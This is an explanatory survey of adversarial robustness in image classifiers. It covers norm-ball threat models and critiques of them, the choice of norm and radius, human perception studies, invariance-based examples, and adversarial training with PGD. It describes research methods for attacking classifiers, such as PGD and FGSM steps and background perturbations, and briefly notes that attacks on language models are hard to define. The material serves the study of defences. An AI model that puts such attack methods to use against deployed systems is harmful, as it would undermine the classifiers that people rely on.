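| Any change that preserves the content | Chance | Streaming a pirated boxing match |
| Any input that seems genuine to a person | The attacker | Walking past guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| Any input with the required content or function | The attacker | Spam and malware |
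| Any input at all | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The norm ball most closely matches the top row, the only one without a convincing example. People who illegally stream a boxing match must keep it watchable, but their viewers readily accept cropping or a film of somebody's television. Spammers often create an image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. Subtle changes can still help an attacker, for instance by delaying detection, but an attacker who fails with one can make a bigger change or start from a different image.

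The ball is also a poor model of undetectable changes. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change in every p-norm.

Gilmer and colleagues went through the stories that defence papers told to justify the rules, and in each case found an easier attack:

- Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. This works in any light and from any angle, and it takes no knowledge of machine learning.
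- Malware authors can rewrite or encrypt their code in countless ways, and have no reason to stay close to a randomly chosen malicious file.
- An impostor at a guarded door has to fool the guard as well as the camera, so a good prosthetic mask beats a pair of specially patterned glasses.
- A driver who makes a traffic camera misread a licence plate only guarantees that a person will review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate hides it from people too.
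- A forger who makes a cash machine misread a cheque leaves an image that doesn't match the transaction, which a bank teller can see.

### Attacks that ignore the ball

In the simplest attack in the paper, the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unperturbed images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences raise the error rate on clean images, which makes this attack easier. A network with 95% clean accuracy makes a mistake about once in 20 images, and one with 85% about once in 7.

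Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3. When they let the attacker change only the background, defined as pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel, the digit stayed intact but accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the network's weights or training data, and it took a median of six tries to cause an error.

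A larger radius would not solve this problem, because the background changes were so big that a ball containing them would also contain pictures of other digits. The standard definition would then require the wrong label for those pictures.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the same paper who also helped invent FGSM, disagreed with part of the criticism. He argued that test error isn't a reliable guide to security, because real attackers look for errors that are easy to find and repeat. FGSM inputs occupy a vanishingly small part of the input space, yet undefended models nearly always fail on them. He recommended choosing a model according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. Suppose one network has 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and another has 85% and 60%. The second is more accurate overall only if attackers supply more than one input in seven.

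A year later, in *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) also pointed out that robust risk is "not truly worst case", because it takes the worst perturbation but averages over starting points. An attacker who can choose the starting point needs to find only one mistake and can then repeat it. If a classifier has a 2% error rate, finding a mistake takes 50 tries on average. An attacker with 10,000 tries would then succeed on nearly all the rest, for a total error rate of about 99.5%. Keeping that total down to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it usually leaves the ordinary error rate unchanged or raises it.

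Averaging over starting points does make sense for some attackers. If a guard photographs everyone who arrives at a secure building and arrests anyone the system rejects, an intruder gets only one try. Robust error then gives the share of people who could get in by wearing the right pair of glasses. Goodfellow notes that if intruders can buy the same system and practise at home, a low robust error only makes getting in harder, because they can search for a person whose face will fool the system.

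Later work on security supports the main criticism. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics, and say that practitioners have given these defences low priority as a result. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation for network intrusion detection systems, noting that there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to evade one. This lack of evidence is weaker support than it seems, since a successful evasion may leave no trace. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, conclude that many threats do not justify building a robust model, because attacks are unlikely or a safeguard outside the model works better, but they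 also identify cases where a robust model is necessary.

### Is robustness in the ball at least necessary?

Defenders of the norm ball usually concede that real attackers are not limited to small perturbations, but argue that a model that cannot withstand tiny changes will also fail against larger ones. Carlini and colleagues write that a model that is not robust in the ball will "almost certainly" lack robustness under more realistic threat models, and Mangal and colleagues call robustness in the ball a minimal requirement for security-critical uses.

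The reply is a statement about sets. Let $B(x)$ be the norm ball around $x$, and $A(x)$ the set of inputs that a real attacker could submit in place of $x$. If $A(x)$ contains $B(x)$, then

$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f(x'), y\big) \;\ge\; \max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(f(x'), y\big)$$

because a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. Robust accuracy in the ball is then a ceiling on robust accuracy against the real attacker. A network that scores 60% in the ball can't do better than 60% outside it, though it may do much worse, as the MNIST network did.

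If $A(x)$ does not contain the ball, a failure inside the ball does not imply that the attacker can succeed. For example, a linear malware detector might have two features with weights 10 and 0.1, and a margin of 0.5 on a malicious file. Changing the first feature by 0.1 can lower the margin by 1, so the detector fails in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1. But if the malware stops working when the first feature changes at all, and its author can change the second by up to 4, forty times the radius, the margin falls by at most 0.4 and the detector still catches the file.

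Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel and can produce any image in the ball, apart from rounding, but someone who puts stickers on a road sign does not control the sky behind it or the pixels in the camera. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the norm-bounded attacker is too weak in some respects and too strong in others, since few real attackers completely control the model's input. The inequality also covers inputs that exist but that an attacker with only a handful of queries may never find.

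Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the mismatch matters in practice by training models on adversarial examples that ignored the constraints of the domain, then attacking them with methods that respected those constraints. Unrealistic examples would save a lot of computing time if training on them worked, because one realistic malware example took 45 seconds to generate, against 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic one.

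Training on unrealistic attacks effectively protected a model that detects botnets (networks of hijacked computers) against realistic ones. For text and malware it brought little or no benefit, however many examples Dyrmishi and colleagues used. They found that realistic malware attacks moved files much further than unrealistic ones, and in different directions. The experiment tests whether robustness to unrealistic attacks carries over to realistic ones, rather than whether it is necessary, but it shows that the two kinds of attack can occupy quite different parts of the input space. "Necessary but not sufficient" is therefore a fair description for digital images, but an unsafe assumption for malware.

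### Has the toy problem paid off?

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, evaluation had proved difficult. Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network, and later attacks showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. The best defences at the time trained directly on the norm-ball objective, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other threat models. Gilmer and colleagues recommended presenting such work as basic machine-learning research unless it addressed a realistic attacker.

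Mangal and colleagues are more positive, citing findings that robustness in the norm ball can improve robustness to other changes and make models easier to interpret and to adapt to new tasks. Methods for norm balls can also be reused for some other changes. For example, the rotations of an image do not form a norm ball, but a researcher can describe a rotation by its angle and put a ball around that angle.

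Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Position*. They write that after a decade of work, even robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved, and many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. They think research on large language models is in a worse position because its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image, so it makes sense to require the same answer for nearby images. But a chatbot should never give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the user types, so there is no natural norm ball in which to test it. Gradient-based search also finds the strongest attacks on image classifiers, whereas Rando and colleagues report that human experts still beat automated methods at attacking language models.

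They also consider the opposite reading, that progress looks slow because the field has finally left toy problems for real ones. They answer that research on real vulnerabilities and research for scientific understanding are both worthwhile, but that the second kind needs well-defined problems. If researchers can't make progress on those, they have "little hope" with vaguer ones. Salvatore and colleagues likewise describe adversarial examples as a warm-up for the wider problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

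Both arguments depend on the toy problem sharing a difficulty with the harder ones. The limited transfer that Gilmer and colleagues observed gives reason to doubt this, though it remains possible given the benefits that Mangal and colleagues list. There is a stronger case for using the ball to measure robustness. Because each of those 18 defences had been tested against a specific norm and radius that anyone could check, critics could show that they fell short.

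## How are the norm and the radius chosen, and does the label stay the same inside the ball?

Most researchers take the norm and the radius from earlier papers, so that they can compare results. Four settings are customary for images:

| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Largest change to one value | Largest $\ell_2$ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
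| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the Euclidean length of the longest perturbation in each ball, taking ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their networks with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and later work kept both values. The other two settings became standard through later benchmarks.

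The preference for $\ell_\infty$ goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who argued that a digital sensor cannot register a change smaller than one step of its brightness scale. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", because people also respond to how many pixels change. Their argument covers only changes smaller than one step, or 1/255, so it can't justify a radius of 8/255 or 0.3 (about 76 steps).

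*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives a better argument, based on whether a norm keeps different classes apart. When 1s were excluded because many look like 7s, the closest pair of different digits in the $\ell_1$ norm was a 7 and a 9. They were 3.21 apart in $\ell_2$ but 0.996 apart in $\ell_\infty$, almost the maximum. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 is a change of length 8.4 in $\ell_2$. An $\ell_2$ ball around the 7 large enough to contain that change would therefore also contain the 9, while an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3 contains the change but excludes the 9.

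Many papers give no argument for their choice of norm. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used p-norms in attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had.

### An upper limit on the radius

Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Every ball then contains the same grey image, and the classifier can give that image only one label, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, but they tested only with FGSM, a one-step attack, and a stronger attack would have exposed the error.

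This limit is generous, because the balls around two images of different classes may already overlap at a much smaller radius.

### Why the radii are not comparable

An $\ell_\infty$ ball is a cube centred on the image, and an $\ell_2$ ball is round. In $d$ dimensions, their volumes are

$$V_\infty = (2\epsilon)^d, \qquad V_2 = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\, r^d$$

where $\epsilon$ and $r$ are the radii and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. For CIFAR-10, with $d = 3{,}072$, the cube of radius 8/255 has roughly $10^{696}$ times the volume of the round ball of radius 0.5.

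The cube still doesn't contain the ball. An attacker limited to an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 can change a single colour value by 0.5, which is 16 times the change that the cube allows. The cube extends further than the ball at its corners, where every value changes by the maximum amount. A corner is $\sqrt{d}$ times as far from the centre as the middle of a face, or about 55 times here. A random point in the cube is typically about 1.0 from the centre, so nearly all of the cube lies outside the ball.

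So no single factor converts one radius into the other. The earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 equal-sized weights, had its boundary at a distance of 0.016 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.90 in $\ell_2$. It is therefore not robust at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), although it is robust at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

Radii in the same norm are also hard to compare across datasets. The ImageNet radius is half the CIFAR-10 radius, but an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values, so the longest allowed perturbation has 3.5 times the Euclidean length.

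### How well do p-norms match human perception?

With a good measure of similarity, the ball would contain exactly the images that look the same as the original. P-norm balls leave out some of these images and include others that look different. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives examples of slightly rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 images that look much like the originals but lie at least 0.87 away in $\ell_\infty$, where the maximum distance is 1.

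They then tested the other direction on 399 people across three studies. In each study, one group labelled unaltered images, a second labelled images altered to fool only a network, and a third labelled images altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

| Dataset and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
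|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_0$: about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$: 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The same distance can leave an image readable or unreadable, depending on where the changes are. But the CIFAR-10 distances are 12 times the usual $\ell_2$ radius and three times the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, so their results do not show that labels change at 8/255.

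Sen and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether people notice any change. Participants increased a perturbation step by step until a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat looked just noticeably different. The analysis included the 42 people who passed attention checks.

A comparison of two perturbations of the cat photograph rules out every p-norm as a measure of what people notice. Both perturbations changed 288 red values by the same amount $a$, so both had the p-norm $a \cdot 288^{1/p}$. If any p-norm matched perception, people would notice the two at the same $a$. But the median participant noticed the change at 62 steps out of 255 when the changed pixels were scattered at random, and at 37 steps when they lay around the cat's eyes.

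Among the measures that Sen and colleagues tried, including some designed for image quality, $p = 3$ came closest to people's judgements but left much of the variation unexplained. This mismatch is a problem for anyone who uses the ball to model undetectable attacks. It matters less for the definition of robust risk, which requires the correct label to stay the same but allows visible changes.

### Other values of p, and how attacks spread their changes

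In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) attacked nine network architectures on four datasets, using values of $p$ from 1 to 2. They measured how concentrated each perturbation was in a few pixels and how smoothly it varied across the image. Values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave a better balance of sparsity and smoothness than the usual 1 or 2. They did not test people, so whether these perturbations are also harder to see remains open.

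Duhme and colleagues also observe that researchers often set the radius arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few examples. They instead choose, for each network, dataset and norm, the radius that cuts accuracy to a third of its original value. This makes attacks comparable, but it would not work as a test of robustness, because every network would score a third of its original accuracy by construction.

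Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether $\ell_1$ attacks depend on making large changes to a few pixels. They kept the $\ell_1$ limit and added a cap on the change to any single colour value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. The largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the perturbations spread over nearly three times as many colour values.

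The attack has to apply the cap while it searches. On CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded on 92% of images when it searched under the cap, but on only 4% when Shirian and colleagues clipped its finished perturbations to the same cap. Results were more mixed for networks trained to resist attacks, and on some of them one attack needed changes larger than the cap allowed. For ordinary networks, at least, the salt-and-pepper look of $\ell_1$ attacks comes largely from the search algorithms, since the ball also contains many successful perturbations that look quite different.

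### Images that change class inside the ball

The standard definition requires a classifier to give a wrong answer wherever the true class changes inside the ball. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such changes around MNIST digits at the usual radius of 0.3. They call the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples because the classifier's answer stays the same when it should change.

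For each test digit, the attack took training images of other digits and slightly rotated, shifted, sheared or resized them, which rarely changes the digit a person sees. It then picked a version close to the test digit and moved each pixel of the test digit towards it by at most 0.3. Forty people labelled the results. The attack reportedly succeeded on 21 of 100 images, or 14 if at least 70% of the viewers had to agree on the new digit. A similar $\ell_0$ attack, which changed 26 pixels on average, succeeded on 55 images, or 48 under the stricter rule.

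Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the experiment to a radius of 0.4. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. At 0.3, the handmade images changed people's answers 26% of the time, slightly more often than the automated ones. At 0.4, the automated images changed people's answers 37% of the time and the handmade ones 88%.

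Arithmetic helps explain the jump. At a radius of 0.3, an attacker can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.7 and paint a new stroke at 0.3 on the black background, which leaves the old stroke much brighter. At 0.4, the old stroke fades to 0.6 and the new one reaches 0.4. At 0.5, the two are equally bright, as in the uniformly grey image.

The consequence is clearest for a certified network, whose designers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no perturbation of up to 0.4 could change its correct answer. On the 100 automated images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but for many of these images it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

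Some evidence suggests that training for robustness makes this failure worse. Among the images at 0.3 that had changed people's answers, Tramèr and colleagues found that an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while Mądry and colleagues' network never did. But that comparison used about 21 images, and in the earlier study by Jacobsen and colleagues the undefended network had also got all of them wrong. Tramèr and colleagues gave better evidence by training a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training improved agreement, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

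### Why no single radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the distance measure. For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives it a different class in people's eyes:

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people assign } x+\delta \text{ to a class other than } y\}$$

If the radius is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, a classifier must give a wrong answer somewhere in the ball to satisfy the definition. If the radius is smaller, the definition doesn't cover larger changes that leave the class the same, and the classifier may fail on them. Some failures remain either way, unless every image of the same class is closer to $x$ than any image of another class.

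No p-norm has that property for photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues removed the tennis ball from a photograph labelled "tennis ball", a change of $\ell_2$ length 23.2. A nearly invisible perturbation of the same photograph had a larger $\ell_2$ length, 24.3. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

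The examples on photographs all use large perturbations, though. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255, four times the customary ImageNet radius, that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print. On CIFAR-10, they cite work showing that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people and that changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. They ran their own experiments on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large perturbations. Those experiments show a problem on MNIST at 0.3 and above and are a reason for caution about larger radii on other datasets, but they do not show that labels change at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet.

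### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reached a more reassuring result in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, where they measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. Their datasets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Radius they considered |
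|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the radius, so balls around these images do not overlap if their classes differ. The figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. The MNIST result also holds at the usual radius of 0.3, since the smallest distance between training images of different classes, 0.737, is more than 0.6. At 0.4, the balls around the closest of these images overlap. On CIFAR-10, overlap begins at a radius of about 27/255.

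Yang and colleagues prove that such a gap makes perfect robust accuracy possible. Suppose every two classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, the image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its label does not change. They conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on these datasets, and they blame current training methods for the tradeoff seen in practice. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on attacked images, withstood an attack on about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images.

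The proof assumes that the classifier has access to the location of every possible member of each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim a perfect classifier for all images only if the datasets are representative. Other kinds of data may not be separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports examples with nearly identical features and different labels in five of 13 datasets.

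### Why both results can be right

Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the datasets. Jacobsen, Tramèr and their colleagues made new images and asked people what they showed. We can't infer the correct labels inside the gap between classes from how wide the gap is.

Suppose inputs lie on a line, and the dataset contains only two points, 0 with label A and 1 with label B. People see every input above 0.2 as B. Balls of radius 0.4 around the two points do not overlap, so a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearer point has perfect robust accuracy at that radius. But it labels inputs between 0.2 and 0.4 as A, even though people see them as B.

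The same applies to the altered MNIST digits. Each one lies within 0.3 of a test digit, and every training image of a different digit is at least 0.812 from that test digit, so the altered image is at least 0.51 from all of them. If the datasets contained every real digit, the ideal classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would give the altered image its original label and disagree with the people who read it as a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST might contain no such images, because its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white.

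A constant label is therefore a stricter requirement than separation. If every point in each ball has the same true label as the image at its centre, balls of different classes cannot share a point, so the classes must be separated. But classes can be separated even when the label changes inside a ball, as the line example shows.

A computer can measure the separation of a dataset on its own, but checking that labels stay constant requires a determined search for altered images that people would label differently. How far an image can change before its label does also varies from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, which makes it hard to set one radius for the whole dataset. Sharif and colleagues considered giving every image its own radius, but without a reliable automatic method, somebody would have to judge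 each image by eye.

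## How does the min-max formulation of Madry and colleagues train a robust network?

With a norm and a radius in hand, robust risk depends only on the network's weights, so training can try to minimise it directly. Mądry and colleagues built their method on this idea and wrote the task as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula is called a min-max problem because it has a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside. Adversarial training is the general name for methods that tackle this problem by training on inputs perturbed by an attack on the current model.

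### From Wald to neural networks

The principle goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it from 1939 onwards. A statistician has to choose a procedure without knowing the true state of the world. Under Wald's minimax rule, the statistician picks the procedure whose highest risk across all possible states is lowest. If procedure A has a risk of 1 in one state and 6 in the other, while B has a risk of 4 in both, the statistician picks B, even though A has the lower average risk when the two states are equally likely.

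Robust optimisation applies the same reasoning to problems with uncertain data. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, explain that a solution that is best for the measured data can become very poor after a small measurement error. The remedy is to define an uncertainty set, which contains every version of the data that might be the true one, and to minimise the cost of the worst version. In least-squares regression, for example, suppose the data matrix $A$ may be wrong by any $\Delta$ whose entries have a combined Euclidean length of at most $\gamma$. Then

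$$\min_x \max_{\|\Delta\|_F\le\gamma}\|(A+\Delta)x-b\|_2 \;=\; \min_x\ \|Ax-b\|_2+\gamma\|x\|_2$$

Guarding against the worst error in the data is therefore the same as penalising large coefficients. The dual norm penalises large weights in the same way in the linear classifiers discussed earlier, where the attacker's gain is $\epsilon\|w\|_*$.

Two groups brought the idea to neural networks in November 2015. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, generated adversarial examples as an intermediate step of learning. Shaham and colleagues put an uncertainty set, such as a norm ball, around every training image and minimised the sum of the highest losses in each set. They considered the exact maximum intractable, so they took a single step based on the linear approximation of the loss. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this step is FGSM. Each update needs one pass through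 the network to build the perturbation and another to change the weights, so they expected training to take twice as long as usual.

The min-max objective predates the 2017 work of Madry and colleagues. They added evidence that a multi-step attack solves the inner problem well enough for training. They also found that robust networks need to be larger, and they tested their networks against much stronger attacks than FGSM.

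### Attack on the inside, training on the outside

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from earlier. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the attacked images.

Because a perturbation of one image has no effect on the loss of another, the maximum of the average loss equals the average of the separate maxima, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out. A computer can therefore attack all the images in a batch in parallel. One round of training goes as follows:

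1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image.
3. Replace each image with its perturbed version and keep its label.
4. Take one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

The next round attacks the updated weights. If the adversarial examples were fixed, the network could learn to resist them while staying vulnerable to new ones.

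### Projected gradient descent

For the attack in the second step, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces any point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. The method has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

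We can follow the steps by hand for a classifier with two inputs. Its score is $2x_1-x_2$, and it answers +1 when the score is positive. The input $(0.5, 0.8)$ has the label +1 and a score of 0.2, so the answer is right. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ equals the score because the label is +1. We set $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.04$, and start at $\delta=0$ to keep the numbers simple. The loss rises when $x_1$ falls and when $x_2$ rises, so every step lowers $x_1$ by 0.04 and raises $x_2$ by 0.04 before projection onto the $\epsilon$-ball.

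| Step | $\delta$ before projection | $\delta$ after projection | Input | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.80) | 0.20 | 0.598 |
| 1 | (−0.04, 0.04) | (−0.04, 0.04) | (0.46, 0.84) | 0.08 | 0.654 |
| 2 | (−0.08, 0.08) | (−0.08, 0.08) | (0.42, 0.88) | −0.04 | 0.713 |
| 3 | (−0.12, 0.12) | (−0.10, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.90) | −0.10 | 0.744 |

The label flips at step 2. Step 3 overshoots the ball, and the projection moves the point back to the corner. A fourth step would end at the same corner. The attack has found the exact maximum, since the dual-norm formula shows that the margin can fall by at most $0.1\times(2+1)=0.3$. PGD reaches the same corner in four steps from a random start such as $(0.06, -0.03)$.

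On a linear model, FGSM reaches the highest loss in one step, because the gradient never changes sign. Taking small steps helps when the loss curves. Suppose that along some direction the loss is 0.2 at the image, rises to 3 at a distance of 0.05, and drops to 0.1 at a distance of 0.1. FGSM follows the gradient at the image and moves the full distance of 0.1, where the loss is only 0.1. PGD with steps of 0.02 goes just past the peak to 0.06, then alternates between 0.04 and 0.06, where the loss is close to its highest.

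In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that PGD often gets caught in such cycles on real networks, though they saw them only on the boundary of the ball. With a fixed step size, an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path, so stopping it then loses nothing. Many attacks succeed long before that. Attacks on an undefended ImageNet network succeeded after a median of three steps, with a radius of 4/255 and a step size of a quarter of the radius.

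Madry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Each weight update on CIFAR-10 therefore takes eight passes through the network, seven for the attack and one for the update, compared with one in ordinary training. They saw no benefit in attacking an image from several starting points at once, because each image gets a new random starting point every time it reappears in training.

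### Danskin's theorem

Gradient descent on robust risk requires the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, but a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s lets us ignore this effect when computing the gradient.

Let $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$, where $S$ is closed and bounded, as a norm ball is. Assume that the loss is differentiable in the weights for every $\delta$, and that this gradient varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

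$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

To train on the perturbed image, we find the worst perturbation, treat it as a constant, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the usual way.

The two-input classifier confirms it. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, its lowest margin in the ball is

$$0.5w_1+0.8w_2-0.1\,(|w_1|+|w_2|)$$

At $w=(2,-1)$, the derivatives of this expression are $0.5-0.1=0.4$ and $0.8+0.1=0.9$. If we hold the perturbed input that PGD found fixed at $(0.4, 0.9)$, the margin is $0.4w_1+0.9w_2$, which has the same derivatives. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to about $(2.02,-0.95)$ and raises the lowest margin from −0.10 to about −0.05. A second step raises it to just above zero, so the classifier is then correct throughout the ball.

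### Where the theorem does not apply

Real networks violate the theorem's assumptions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The kink at zero makes the loss non-smooth in places. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training should practically never land on one.

PGD also finds only local maxima. Madry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the highest point of some smaller region inside the ball, and that the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. The weight update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found, but this is a weaker result because a worse perturbation may remain elsewhere in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but reports that adversarial training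 works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that an attack far from the maximum can make the weight update misleading.

A subtler problem arises when several perturbations tie for the maximum loss. Danskin's theorem then gives the maximum's rate of change in a direction $h$ as the largest value of $h^\top\nabla_\theta L$ among them. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that a step against the gradient at one of the tied perturbations does not always lower the maximum, contrary to a corollary that Mądry and colleagues derived from the theorem.

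Cevher's talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a short counterexample to the corollary. It uses the function $x\delta$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The maximum over $\delta$ is $|x|$, and at $x=0$ every $\delta$ attains this maximum. For $\delta=1$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is 1, so according to the corollary, lowering $x$ should reduce the maximum. But lowering $x$ from 0 raises $|x|$. The original proof shows that the maximum rises along the gradient and concludes that it falls in the opposite direction, which need not be true at a kink.

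The same failure can occur even where a good step exists, unlike at $x=0$, which is already the lowest point of $|x|$. Suppose two perturbations are tied for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. A step along $(-1,-3)$ lowers the first loss at a rate of 10 but raises the second at a rate of 8, so the maximum goes up. A step along $(-1,0)$ would lower both.

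*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of the theorem for convex losses, in which the gradient at any perturbation tied for the highest loss is a subgradient. Subgradient methods converge on convex problems if the steps shrink suitably, even though single steps may increase the loss. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this guarantee does not apply.

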